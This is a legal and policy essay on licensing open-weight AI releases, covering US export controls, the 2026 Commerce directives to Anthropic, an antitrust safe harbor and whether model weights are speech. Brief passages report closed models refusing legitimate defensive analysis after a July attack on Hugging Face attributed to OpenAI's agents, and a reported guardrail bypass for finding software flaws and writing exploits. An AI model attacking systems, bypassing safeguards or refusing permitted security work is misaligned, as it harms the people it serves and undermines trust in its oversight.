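Many opponents of licensing believe that users denied an American open model would download a foreign one. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that shutting down American open releases probably wouldn't slow Chinese progress and would "redirect the global spread of open AI toward Chinese models". Most governments, universities and startups can't afford to train frontier models, the article argues, so they will build on whichever open models exist, and the country that supplies them will gain influence over standards and security. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, according to the article, though it concedes that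 downloads don't automatically become products or revenue.

Just Security's argument is about shutting down open development entirely. How well it applies to licensing depends on which models would be refused. If an American developer wants to publish a model no better than one already available from Alibaba, refusing it makes nobody safer and sends users abroad. If the model is well ahead of every public one, users have no equivalent to switch to, at least for some months. The argument is therefore strong against a license that refuses models for being dangerous in absolute terms. It is much weaker against a license based on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already download, because only the second kind of model would be refused.

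Gomes argues more broadly that restriction can move risk to places where nobody monitors it. He expects people who lose access to use unapproved tools, rely more on foreign cloud providers, or switch to suppliers outside Western regulation. As evidence, he cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

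Both findings show that people get around restrictions, but neither concerns a license for publishing weights. An employee who uses a banned chatbot is using something that already exists, whereas a license could keep a model from becoming public at all. Smuggling shows that some chips reached China, but not how many more would have without controls. Gomes says restriction may reduce visibility "without proportionally reducing risk", which allows that it reduces risk somewhat.

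People who oppose restrictions should also be careful about citing him, because he wants safeguards built into chips rather than unconditional openness. One of his proposed rules would tie models at roughly the current frontier to verified installations to prevent unauthorized copying, which seems hard to reconcile with letting anyone download the weights. For the most powerful models, his plan could be stricter than a license, which allows free copying once the government has approved the release.

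### The 2024 advice and the White House's support

In July 2024, opponents of licensing had support from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. Its report on open weights, ordered by President Biden, found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time, but also too little to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks, evaluate the evidence, and be ready to act if the risks grew. The same year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered open models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after an intense backlash.

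Open models have since come much closer to the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the best closed models lead the best open ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on tests of practical biology lab knowledge and troubleshooting. Other leading open models did about as well, so OpenAI could reasonably say that its release added little risk.

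That reasoning is flawed when every developer relies on it in turn. The 2026 safety report warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5 percent over the one before, no single release would look alarming, but together they would raise it by about 63 percent. The NTIA's advice to keep monitoring was meant to catch this sort of change, but according to the threat-actor paper, there is still no clear mechanism for moving from monitoring to restriction. The NTIA report is therefore weak support for doing nothing in 2026. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how much more risk open models carry than closed ones.

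The Trump administration favors open weights more strongly than the NTIA did. The White House declared "strong support" for open models in November, which The Straits Times attributes to the cheaper and more dependable options they give startups. Kratsios has also backed open models publicly. But *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security left out open-weight AI. The administration is also considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, including open ones. It seems to want American open models to win, which is different from keeping all open models free of conditions.

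### Notice before release, or a power to refuse

Requiring notice would be a much lighter condition than requiring a license. A developer would tell an agency, perhaps 30 days ahead, that it planned to publish a model, and could publish when the period ended. The competition and displacement arguments hardly apply, since the model still comes out and users have little reason to go elsewhere, unless the notice period is long enough for a rival to overtake it. The scrutiny argument doesn't count against notice either. If the agency let outside researchers test the weights during those 30 days, the model would get more scrutiny, and the developer could fix any problems they found before release. The NTIA's advice also supports notice, because officials need to know about releases in advance to monitor them.

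The compliance-cost argument also applies to a notice requirement, but with much less force. A short form would cost a startup almost nothing. Costs would rise if the agency also demanded test results, and would become absurd if every modified model on Hugging Face needed its own form. Free-speech objections, which are for the courts to settle, are also stronger against a power to refuse licenses than against a notice requirement.

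Opponents have a better reason to distrust notice: it could become a power to refuse release. The R Street Institute argues that Commerce's 18-day takedown of Anthropic's models in June helped Chinese developers of open models and showed that Washington had "a kill switch". A takedown order doesn't work on weights that are already public, but notice would tell officials about a powerful model while an order could still stop its release. Supporters of licensing would see that as the purpose of notice. A developer who trusted the government less might agree to a notice rule only if the law also specified what officials could do during the 30-day notice period.

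## The argument for attaching conditions elsewhere

Some writers would let developers publish weights without permission, accepting that officials can't recall them afterward. They would instead attach duties to things that developers and users still need and that the government can control or offer, such as chips, hosting, legal protection or permission to use AI in a hospital. This approach is hardest to apply to a person who has already downloaded the weights and runs them on a private machine, because that person may need nothing more from anyone.

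### Export controls after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, meaning stages that everyone has to pass through and that a few companies control. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, now works on AI policy at the Law Reform Institute.

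He begins with the June 12 directive to Anthropic, which required a license before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners on June 26, and Fable returned on July 1 with more safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved US institutions.

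In that case Anthropic controlled access to the model and could readmit customers group by group. A developer that has published its weights no longer has that control.

Officials and other writers have raised several controls that would act after publication, and some do better than others on a rough application of Khawam's test. Stout recounts that in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested putting companies on the Entity List if their distillation amounts to theft. American firms often need a license to supply a listed company with specified goods, software or technology. A listing could hurt a lab that needs American chips for its next model, but the last model would keep working on every machine that has a copy. In practice the list also names foreign parties, so it gives Washington little leverage over an American developer. Terms on chip sales, too, can influence only what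 a developer does next.

Hosting companies are a better target for conditions on models that are already public. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models with Huawei's telecom strategy, in which the seller gives one part away, charges for the services around it and gains from the customer's dependence. A government can find and fine the companies that sell those services. If it barred American cloud companies from hosting a model, everyone who rents access to that model from them would lose it.

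A rule on hosts would affect many people. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that in August, 60 percent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. He notes that OpenRouter's records miss companies that run the weights on their own machines. A rule on hosts would miss those companies too, and it would give other companies a reason to do the same.

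The National Law Review article also notes that a company subject to US export controls can risk violating them through the way it uses a Chinese model. That risk will make a defense contractor careful but will do little to deter a criminal.

### A safe harbor in exchange for open weights

Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer start from a different problem, which is that American labs publish too few good open models. Their October proposal, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, would have the government obtain more of them by offering a legal favor. It works as follows:

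1. Leading labs want to cooperate on safety and against theft and distillation, but they fear that antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, will treat their cooperation as collusion.
2. Congress gives them a safe harbor, meaning protection from antitrust liability for this cooperation.
3. A lab that claims the protection commits to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule.
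4. Independent evaluators assess the risks of each model, and the lab publishes it once it passes.

The schedule matters because American open releases are now one-offs, and a business can't plan around a model that may have no successor. Developers have built 151,448 modified models on Alibaba's Qwen family, 2.6 times as many as on all of Meta's models. Chinese labs also set looser terms for users. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81 percent of the Chinese ones carry one of two very permissive standard licenses, compared with 29 percent of the American ones.

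The three authors expect regular American releases to lower prices, since any cloud company could host the models and competition would push the price toward the cost of computing. Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese models. According to Uren, a November report by two Republican-led House panels found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. The panels also want a domestic alternative, so the proposal addresses a concern already raised in Congress.

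### What the safe harbor is worth

The trade works only if labs want antitrust protection enough to give something up for it, and antitrust officials doubt they need it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that current law has room for safety cooperation and offered the labs a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the antitrust laws don't prohibit genuine collaboration on safety and security.

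An article in Just Security argues that the law isn't clear enough for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs about security. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used models that were already public. Lawfare suggests that they may have feared that sharing unreleased models would bring closer scrutiny from regulators.

The antitrust risk depends on what the labs would do together. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of the technical signs of hacking attacks was unlikely to raise concerns, and sharing the signs of distillation attacks is similar. Agreeing to slow down development is far riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could see such a pact as competitors restricting output, and that existing statutory safe harbors protect it only in part. *Trump Admin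 Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

A narrow safe harbor may therefore be too weak an incentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperating against distillation would save a lab $500 million a year, and that publishing a good open model would cost it $300 million in lost sales. The lab would accept the trade. Now suppose that Justice Department guidance lets labs do most of this cooperation without a new law, securing $400 million of the savings. The safe harbor would then add only $100 million, and the lab would decline. Congress could make the offer more attractive by covering agreements to slow down, but Ferguson worries about those agreements. The release duty partly addresses his concern, because it would create cheap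 rivals to the labs' own products.

### Who evaluates, and what happens on failure

The proposal's summary describes the evaluations only as independent tests of risk. It doesn't name an evaluator, set a pass mark or give a consequence for failing. The trade could turn out very differently depending on how Congress filled those gaps.

The evaluator could be CAISI or a private firm. The Institute for Security and Technology, writing about OpenAI's plan, noted that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government body might test their models faster and more independently than a new private industry. It also warned that a mandatory test has force only if the agency has the staff to carry it out. Under the safe-harbor plan, a staff shortage could let the labs go on cooperating under legal protection while the models they owed the public waited to be tested.

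A sensible pass mark would be based on the model's marginal risk with its safeguards removed. Gupta, Fuller and Speer want releases that are strong enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and harmless to the labs' intellectual property. They believe such models exist, but only in a narrow zone. That zone may be very narrow in programming, where the skill that makes a model useful to a software company also helps it find flaws to attack.

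The intellectual property condition is awkward too, because publishing weights makes distillation easier, and labs hold back even their older models partly because they fear distillation. A customer of a closed model usually sees only its output, whereas someone with the weights can see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which teaches a student model much more per prompt. Releasing a model a generation behind the lab's best would limit the loss, but that model might not beat the Chinese alternatives.

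If a lab keeps its antitrust protection after its model fails, it has a reason to submit models that will fail. But if it loses the protection at once, it has a reason to look for a lenient evaluator or submit a weak model. One workable rule would require the lab to submit a safer replacement by a fixed date or lose the protection. Congress would also have to define "capable", perhaps by requiring the model to match the best public one on a list of ordinary tasks.

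Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a simpler duty, requiring large labs to publish small "analog" models distilled from their biggest closed ones so that outsiders could use them for safety research. Small models would be easier to clear for release than large ones, but they would do less to win customers back from Qwen or DeepSeek.

The Manhattan Institute proposal is mainly a way to get more open models, and it does less to stop dangerous ones. A developer that doesn't want antitrust protection has no obligations under it, so a startup could still publish a dangerous distilled model untested.

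### Regulating what people do with models

Another group would regulate the use of AI rather than the models. The IEEE Spectrum article *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* made this case in February 2026. According to a summary by the technology site AI-Radar, the article argues that copies of a released model cost almost nothing, so licenses and limits on open weights burden companies that obey them while others get around them. It proposes sorting deployments by risk and imposing heavier duties on riskier ones. A general consumer chatbot would carry light duties such as transparency. A system that helps choose a patient's treatment would presumably carry heavier ones, whether it ran on a closed model or a downloaded one.

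Some of this law already exists. An article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which protects patient data whatever software a hospital uses. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues that prosecutors should likewise pursue "conduct, not code".

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents illustrates this argument. Hugging Face's staff asked closed models to help analyze the intrusion, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the work on their own servers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The defenders needed much the same skills as an attacker, so a rule about conduct could distinguish between them in a way that a rule about the model could not.

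An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) also argues that anyone who certifies a model before release would have to foresee every tool and setting it might meet, including tools that don't exist yet. It recommends continuous oversight of consequential activities, much as governments oversee driving and medicine. The argument is strong against relying on a single test for everything but weaker against a narrow test, since an evaluator can check whether a model gives useful help with a virus without foreseeing all its other uses.

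The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups, compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, not the toolmaker. That works because one person with a hammer can do limited damage before the police arrive, and because the threat of prison deters most people. Neither reason applies to someone who is willing to start a pandemic.

Regulating use can also produce more regulation than licensing models. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, discusses another writer's thesis that use-based rules sound friendlier to markets but often reach much further. A license for the strongest models might apply to five or ten companies, while rules on use could apply to every clinic, bank and school that installs one of those models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that rules on either models or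 uses would deal well with the most distinctive frontier risks, and would instead aim a statute at large AI developers as companies. That could cover a lab's conduct before it publishes anything, but it would miss small labs.

### Comparing the conditions

| Approach | The duty | Who bears it | What the government withholds | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls at chokepoints | Get a license, or meet its terms, before supplying a restricted party | Suppliers, and through them the developers that depend on them | The license, and so the goods or services | Mostly not for goods and listed companies; perhaps for new duties on hosts |
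| Safe harbor for open weights | Publish capable models on a schedule after they pass a risk evaluation | Labs that claim the protection | Protection from antitrust liability | Yes, for a statutory safe harbor; agencies can already issue guidance |
| Rules on use | Meet safeguards that rise with the risk of the use | Businesses and professionals that deploy AI | Permission to operate that way, backed by fines or prosecution | Not where laws such as HIPAA already apply; yes for general risk tiers |

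If someone in Ohio downloads a powerful open model to a home server and then disconnects the server from the internet, export controls barely apply, because that person is exporting nothing and already owns the hardware. The safe-harbor trade puts no duty on users, so it would help only if the model came from a participating lab, in which case evaluators would have tested it before the download.

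Rules on use apply to this person, but officials can enforce them only after noticing the use. That is easy enough with a doctor, who has patients, records and a medical license to lose. Police learn of a fraudster when victims complain. Someone designing a virus may go unnoticed while the work is still on a computer, but making the virus would take materials and equipment, and the government could require companies that sell custom DNA to screen their orders. A hacker needs nothing physical, so the remaining defense is for everyone else to fix their software first.

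The essay *Responsibility follows control* concedes that such cases may need something stronger. It proposes placing each duty on whoever controls the relevant decision, and blocking an open release only if product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Fraud and bad medical advice would rarely meet that condition. A model that gave real help with a pandemic virus might, and the government would then need some power to refuse its release.

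## Whether Commerce and the president could lawfully require a license

In June 2026 Commerce took two closed models offline with a single export-control letter and no new act of Congress. Doing the same to an open-weight release would be harder, mainly because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude published technology and software.

### The published exclusion

Under *§ 734.7 Published*, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) don't cover unclassified technology or software that has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The examples include libraries, open conferences and "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". A developer who uploads weights to Hugging Face for anyone to download appears to meet this test. Danger isn't part of the test, so the exclusion applies equally to a model that could design a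 virus.

User terms complicate this a little. The permissive licenses on most large Chinese releases put almost no limits on sharing the weights. Meta's Llama terms are a harder case, because anyone may share the weights but the conditions still apply to whoever receives them. An official who wanted to stop such a release could argue that those conditions restrict dissemination, though they look more like restrictions on use. A developer who gave weights only to verified researchers would clearly fall outside the exclusion. The tiered releases that some safety writers recommend therefore have less protection from export control than weights that anyone can download.

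Whether BIS can control first publication is a harder question. The exclusion applies when someone "has" made the technology public. The EAR covers the weights until they are uploaded, so officials could argue that the upload is itself an unlicensed export. The developer would reply that the upload publishes and exports the weights at the same moment, so no unpublished technology leaves the country.

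BIS's older guidance, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), supports the developer. Under it, a scientist needed no license to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal, because the EAR didn't cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". BIS rewrote section 734.7 in 2016, so this guidance no longer settles the question. But the current text similarly protects a manuscript, algorithm or "computer-readable dataset" that an author sends to foreign editors or to researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends it to become public. It would be odd for BIS to let an author send a draft abroad freely and then require a license to post the final version. On the present wording, a first public upload probably needs no license, although courts have yet to apply the section to model weights.

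BIS can change the wording, and it has done so for guns. Under paragraph (c), certain files for making firearms stay under the EAR even after someone posts them online, if they are "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. BIS wrote this exception when it took over many firearms from the State Department's control list. A court order of March 6, 2020 held up the transfer of the related software and technology. In *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), BIS announced that the transfer could proceed because the order had been vacated.

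BIS could write a similar paragraph for the weights of models above some threshold. Weights resemble a gun file in that people load both into a machine that then does the work. The exclusion is therefore a good defense against attempts to stop a release under the existing rules, but it offers little protection if officials are willing to amend them.

### The weight controls of 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried once to license model weights by rule, and that rule excluded open models. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before President Biden left office, added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled items. According to a summary on Mondaq, the rule required a license to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. A model with a trillion weights would reach that threshold after about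 17 trillion tokens of training text, assuming six operations per weight per token.

The rule also covered some weights produced abroad using advanced chips made with American technology. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send controlled weights anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo. So the rule would mostly have kept advanced weights out of a few hostile countries, and out of poorly protected data centers elsewhere.

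A draft dated December 10, 2024, which leaked before publication, gives BIS's reasons for exempting open weights. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* reports two of them: the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and the benefits of letting developers publish without a license "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The word "currently" suggests that BIS believed it could require such a license and had chosen not to for the time being. The article adds that BIS couldn't have controlled open weights anyway, which is true of files already in circulation but not of a first upload.

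In the same draft, BIS also promised not to require a license for any closed model weaker than the best open one. Controlling a closed model would make little sense when a better one was free. But under that clause, every strong open release, wherever it came from, would have lifted controls from some closed models. Open models are now only months behind closed ones on hacking tests, so the clause would have lifted controls from most closed models within a year of their release.

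The licensing requirement was never enforced. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, and on May 13 Commerce announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and would remain so until Commerce finished rescinding it. Commerce rescinded it in its November 2026 chip rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the change took effect on November 19 and removed 4E091 along with the provision on foreign-made weights.

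The control list now has no entry written for model weights, open or closed. BIS can still regulate unpublished weights, because most goods and technology that aren't on the list fall under the EAR in a residual category. Items in that category usually need no license, but BIS can require one in particular cases.

### The letters to Anthropic

In June 2026, while 4E091 was still formally in force, Commerce sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for specified transactions without any public rule being issued. Anthropic received the letter on June 12 and complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had been given no specific details of the national security concern.

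The law firm Mayer Brown reports in an analysis on Mondaq that Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the letter himself and that the license requirement covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, another American company had warned senior officials that researchers knew a way around the models' guardrails, which someone could use to have the models find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

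The second letter, on June 26, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees as well as the trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. On June 30 Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. The restoration came with an agreement between Anthropic and the government, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The headline on Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as "a fragile truce".

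Commerce cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. That section lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The other was EAR section 744.22, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for an item subject to the EAR. BIS can do this only if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

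Mayer Brown found Commerce's use of both grounds novel. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and Commerce didn't identify the item. Commerce also treated a customer's remote use of a model as an export, although BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had told cloud companies that remote access to software wasn't an export. It used a provision about spies in particular countries to restrict all foreign persons worldwide, which Mayer Brown called "without precedent".

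Congress's actions also suggest doubt about the power. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already could. BIS had lobbied for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but the bill has not become law.

### The same grounds and an open release

Requiring a license for open releases would avoid the weakest parts of Commerce's case against Anthropic. When a developer publishes weights, a foreign user receives a file, so Commerce wouldn't need to show that remote access is an export. It also wouldn't need the new theory that a model is controlled technology separate from its weights, because BIS had already controlled weights as technology in 2025. The military-intelligence ground would be easier to support on the facts too, because China's intelligence services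 could download an open model themselves, whereas with a closed model Commerce has to worry about a customer passing on access.

But section 744.22 covers only items subject to the EAR, so the exclusion for published material still applies. Suppose BIS learns on Monday that an American lab will publish a dangerous model on Friday, and on Tuesday sends the lab a letter requiring a license. Until Friday, the letter has a fairly strong legal basis, and the lab couldn't send the weights to its London office or store them on a server in Singapore without a license. If the lab publishes the weights on Friday anyway, it would argue that they left the EAR as they became public, and the government would argue that the lab had violated a license requirement already in place. The lab has the stronger argument under the current text.

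A lab that released its model anyway would still be taking a large risk. A willful violation of the Export Control Reform Act can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and few executives would upload a model based on their lawyers' reading of section 734.7. A letter of doubtful legality could therefore delay an open release for as long as the lab chose to negotiate, much as Anthropic did.

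Section 4817 itself bars Commerce from controlling technology that falls within certain exemptions in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president's main sanctions law. One exemption protects "information or informational materials", and Congress wrote it to keep embargoes from blocking works such as books and films. Whether a file of weights counts as informational material is untested. A developer would argue that it does, and the argument would resemble the free-speech one.

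Both grounds also depend on officials knowing about the release in advance. BIS can write to Meta or Nvidia, whose plans are often public, but not to a lab it doesn't know about. A notice requirement would remove that obstacle.

### The encryption precedent

The government has dealt with dangerous public software before. In the 1990s it required a license to put strong encryption code where foreigners could get it. It treated strong encryption almost as a weapon because foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide their messages.

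Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both his code and the paper that explained it. He sued, and the trial court held that both were speech. Rozenshtein (2024) notes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the trial judge extended that holding even to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

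In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, on narrower grounds. The panel was judging the EAR because responsibility for encryption had by then moved to Commerce. It held that programmers use source code to exchange ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and it declined to rule on object code. It also objected that licensing officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline, and no duty to justify a refusal promptly in court.

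The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so it is not binding. According to Rozenshtein, the government then settled and Bernstein could post his work. Other courts have still followed the opinion's reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another dispute over export controls, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code.

Commerce retreated in January 2000 and let people publish encryption source code freely as long as they notified the government. A version of that arrangement survives in section 742.15(b), and published encryption software stays under the EAR unless its source code meets the conditions there. The main condition is an email to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and a coordinator at the NSA with the code's web address or a copy of the code, though since 2021 only code that uses nonstandard cryptography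 has needed the email. Code that meets the conditions is not subject to the EAR, and BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* lists free apps posted online among the common examples of exempt items.

This precedent helps both sides. BIS has attached a condition to posting a file on the open internet for more than 25 years, so such a condition wouldn't be new to American law. But the condition is only to send an email, with no need to wait for an answer. Commerce adopted it after its stricter system lost in court, though no final ruling that licensing was unconstitutional forced the change. A developer who had to wait 30 days, or could be refused, would face a burden that the encryption rule doesn't impose.

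### Whether weights are speech

If weights are speech, a release license is a prior restraint, a rule that requires government permission before someone speaks. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech. If weights are mostly machinery, a license is closer to the approval a new drug needs before sale.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sees weights as machinery rather than speech. He argues that people write source code partly for other people to read, while developers distribute weights for machines to execute. Even an expert has to run a model or analyze it with a computer to learn anything from its billions of numbers. He compares weights to object code. The trial court in Bernstein's case treated object code as speech, but courts have since been reluctant to do so.

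He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr to answer the claim that weights communicate something about the model. Handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how that padlock works, but this doesn't make selling padlocks speech. If conveying information were enough to make an act speech, robbing a bank would be speech because it shows others how to rob one.

Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. If someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, the government would have to justify its restriction under a moderate standard. Users might also have a right to run models, as they do to play video games, though he thinks most people can exercise it through closed models or the cloud. That second argument is incomplete, because researchers who want to retrain a model or look inside it can't do so through a chatbot.

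Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He separates the algorithm that runs a model from the weights it runs on. He accepts that algorithms are instructions, which the government can regulate fairly freely, but argues that the weights are data representing an enormous body of human speech selected by the developer. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive, even when software does much of the compiling. Paradis argues that the same principle applies when a developer compresses the compilation into weights.

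On this view, a law that restricts publishing language models must survive strict scrutiny, so the government would have to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Paradis doesn't think it matters that people can't read a model's weights, because a compact disc is also unreadable without a player, and the First Amendment protects even instrumental music that states no idea. He adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC, and that China's censors audit training data because models carry points of view.

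His best examples concern censorship. They would be a strong defense against a license that officials refused because of a model's politics, but they are less convincing against one that depends on whether a model can break into a power station. His distinction between algorithm and data also fits language models badly. The public algorithm for running one is short and useless without the weights, which account for nearly all the difference between a model that can write an attack and one that can't.

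In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court could likewise treat weights as speech and still uphold a restriction on distributing them, if the restriction served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and went no further than necessary.

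Under either test, the details of the license would matter a great deal. Paradis objects specifically to laws that target a model's size, which a threshold in computing operations would do. A capability threshold with a test of marginal risk would be easier to defend, because a court could strike down a refusal that made nobody safer.

### Building the license for a hostile court

Ben Vagle argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 28, 2026) that it is unclear whether weights are speech, and that any regime that licenses them should include First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible because a court ruling could take years, and a license would not have protected anyone if it were struck down after several dangerous releases.

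The classic list of protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before theaters could show them. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short fixed period and to go to court itself if it wanted to stop a film, and it required the court's ruling to be quick. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit panel applied the same list to encryption licenses and found all three protections missing.

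Of the proposals now in Congress, the October bill comes closest to this standard because it would leave the decision to a judge. The American AI Security Act sets a deadline, but a developer who disagreed with the NSA's recommendations would presumably have to sue. Classified benchmarks like those in the June executive order would be a particular problem in a license, because a developer can hardly contest a standard it isn't allowed to see.

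These protections create a risk that model weights will be released because the agency missed its deadline. Under *Freedman*, a censor that misses its deadline can't keep blocking the film, and a release of weights would be permanent. Congress could reduce the risk by funding the testing agency properly and letting it ask a judge for a short extension, but it couldn't remove the risk without giving officials the open-ended delay that the panel condemned.

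### Limits on court review

Developers might struggle to get a court to review an export-control license requirement. Most people who sue a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from that review and from the requirement to consult the public before making a rule. BIS could therefore add weights to the exceptions in section 734.7 by publishing a rule that took effect immediately.

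A developer can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that a control violates the Constitution, which courts will generally hear. It can also argue that Commerce acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave it, but in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court limited this claim to extreme cases in which an agency defies a specific prohibition in a statute. This makes the free-speech question more important, because it may be the only argument against a weight control that a court would fully consider.

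Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive in the Anthropic letter, partly on the ground that it exceeded Commerce's statutory authority. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Controls that officials soon withdraw are hard to challenge, and a letter that delayed an open release by three weeks would be too.

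Agencies must also submit new rules to Congress, which has 60 days to use a fast procedure for rejecting them. GAO decided that even Commerce's May 2025 announcement that it wouldn't enforce the weight controls counted as a rule. But the requirement doesn't cover rules of "particular applicability", which GAO describes as those addressed to an identified entity about its own circumstances. A letter to one developer appears to fit that description, so Commerce could block a release without consulting the public or reporting to Congress.

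### What the president could do alone

An executive order directs the executive branch, and it can bind private companies only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president the power it uses. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952 when it blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. Without a statute, a president can set up voluntary reviews like those in the June order, tell agencies which powers to use first, and decide much about what the government buys. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of political neutrality. A similar order could limit federal purchases to models whose developers had submitted to testing. That would matter to Microsoft or Google but would have little effect on a lab that gives its weights away.

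The president has far more power over exports, because Congress granted export control authority to the president and had Commerce exercise it. Trump could order BIS to add an exception to section 734.7 for powerful weights and require a license for them. The disclaimer in the June order wouldn't stop him, because it doesn't affect powers granted by other laws, and he could revoke it anyway.

The president would be using an export law to govern publication at home. Mailing a drive of weights to another American in the United States is not an export. Posting the file online makes it available abroad, so an export license requirement would in practice be a requirement to get a license to publish, and a developer could ask a court to treat it that way. Developers would also invoke the rule that agencies need clear authority from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political importance,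 though how strictly courts apply that rule to national security is unsettled. A statute that expressly covered open weights would answer the objection that existing law doesn't authorize the license, but it would not resolve the First Amendment question.

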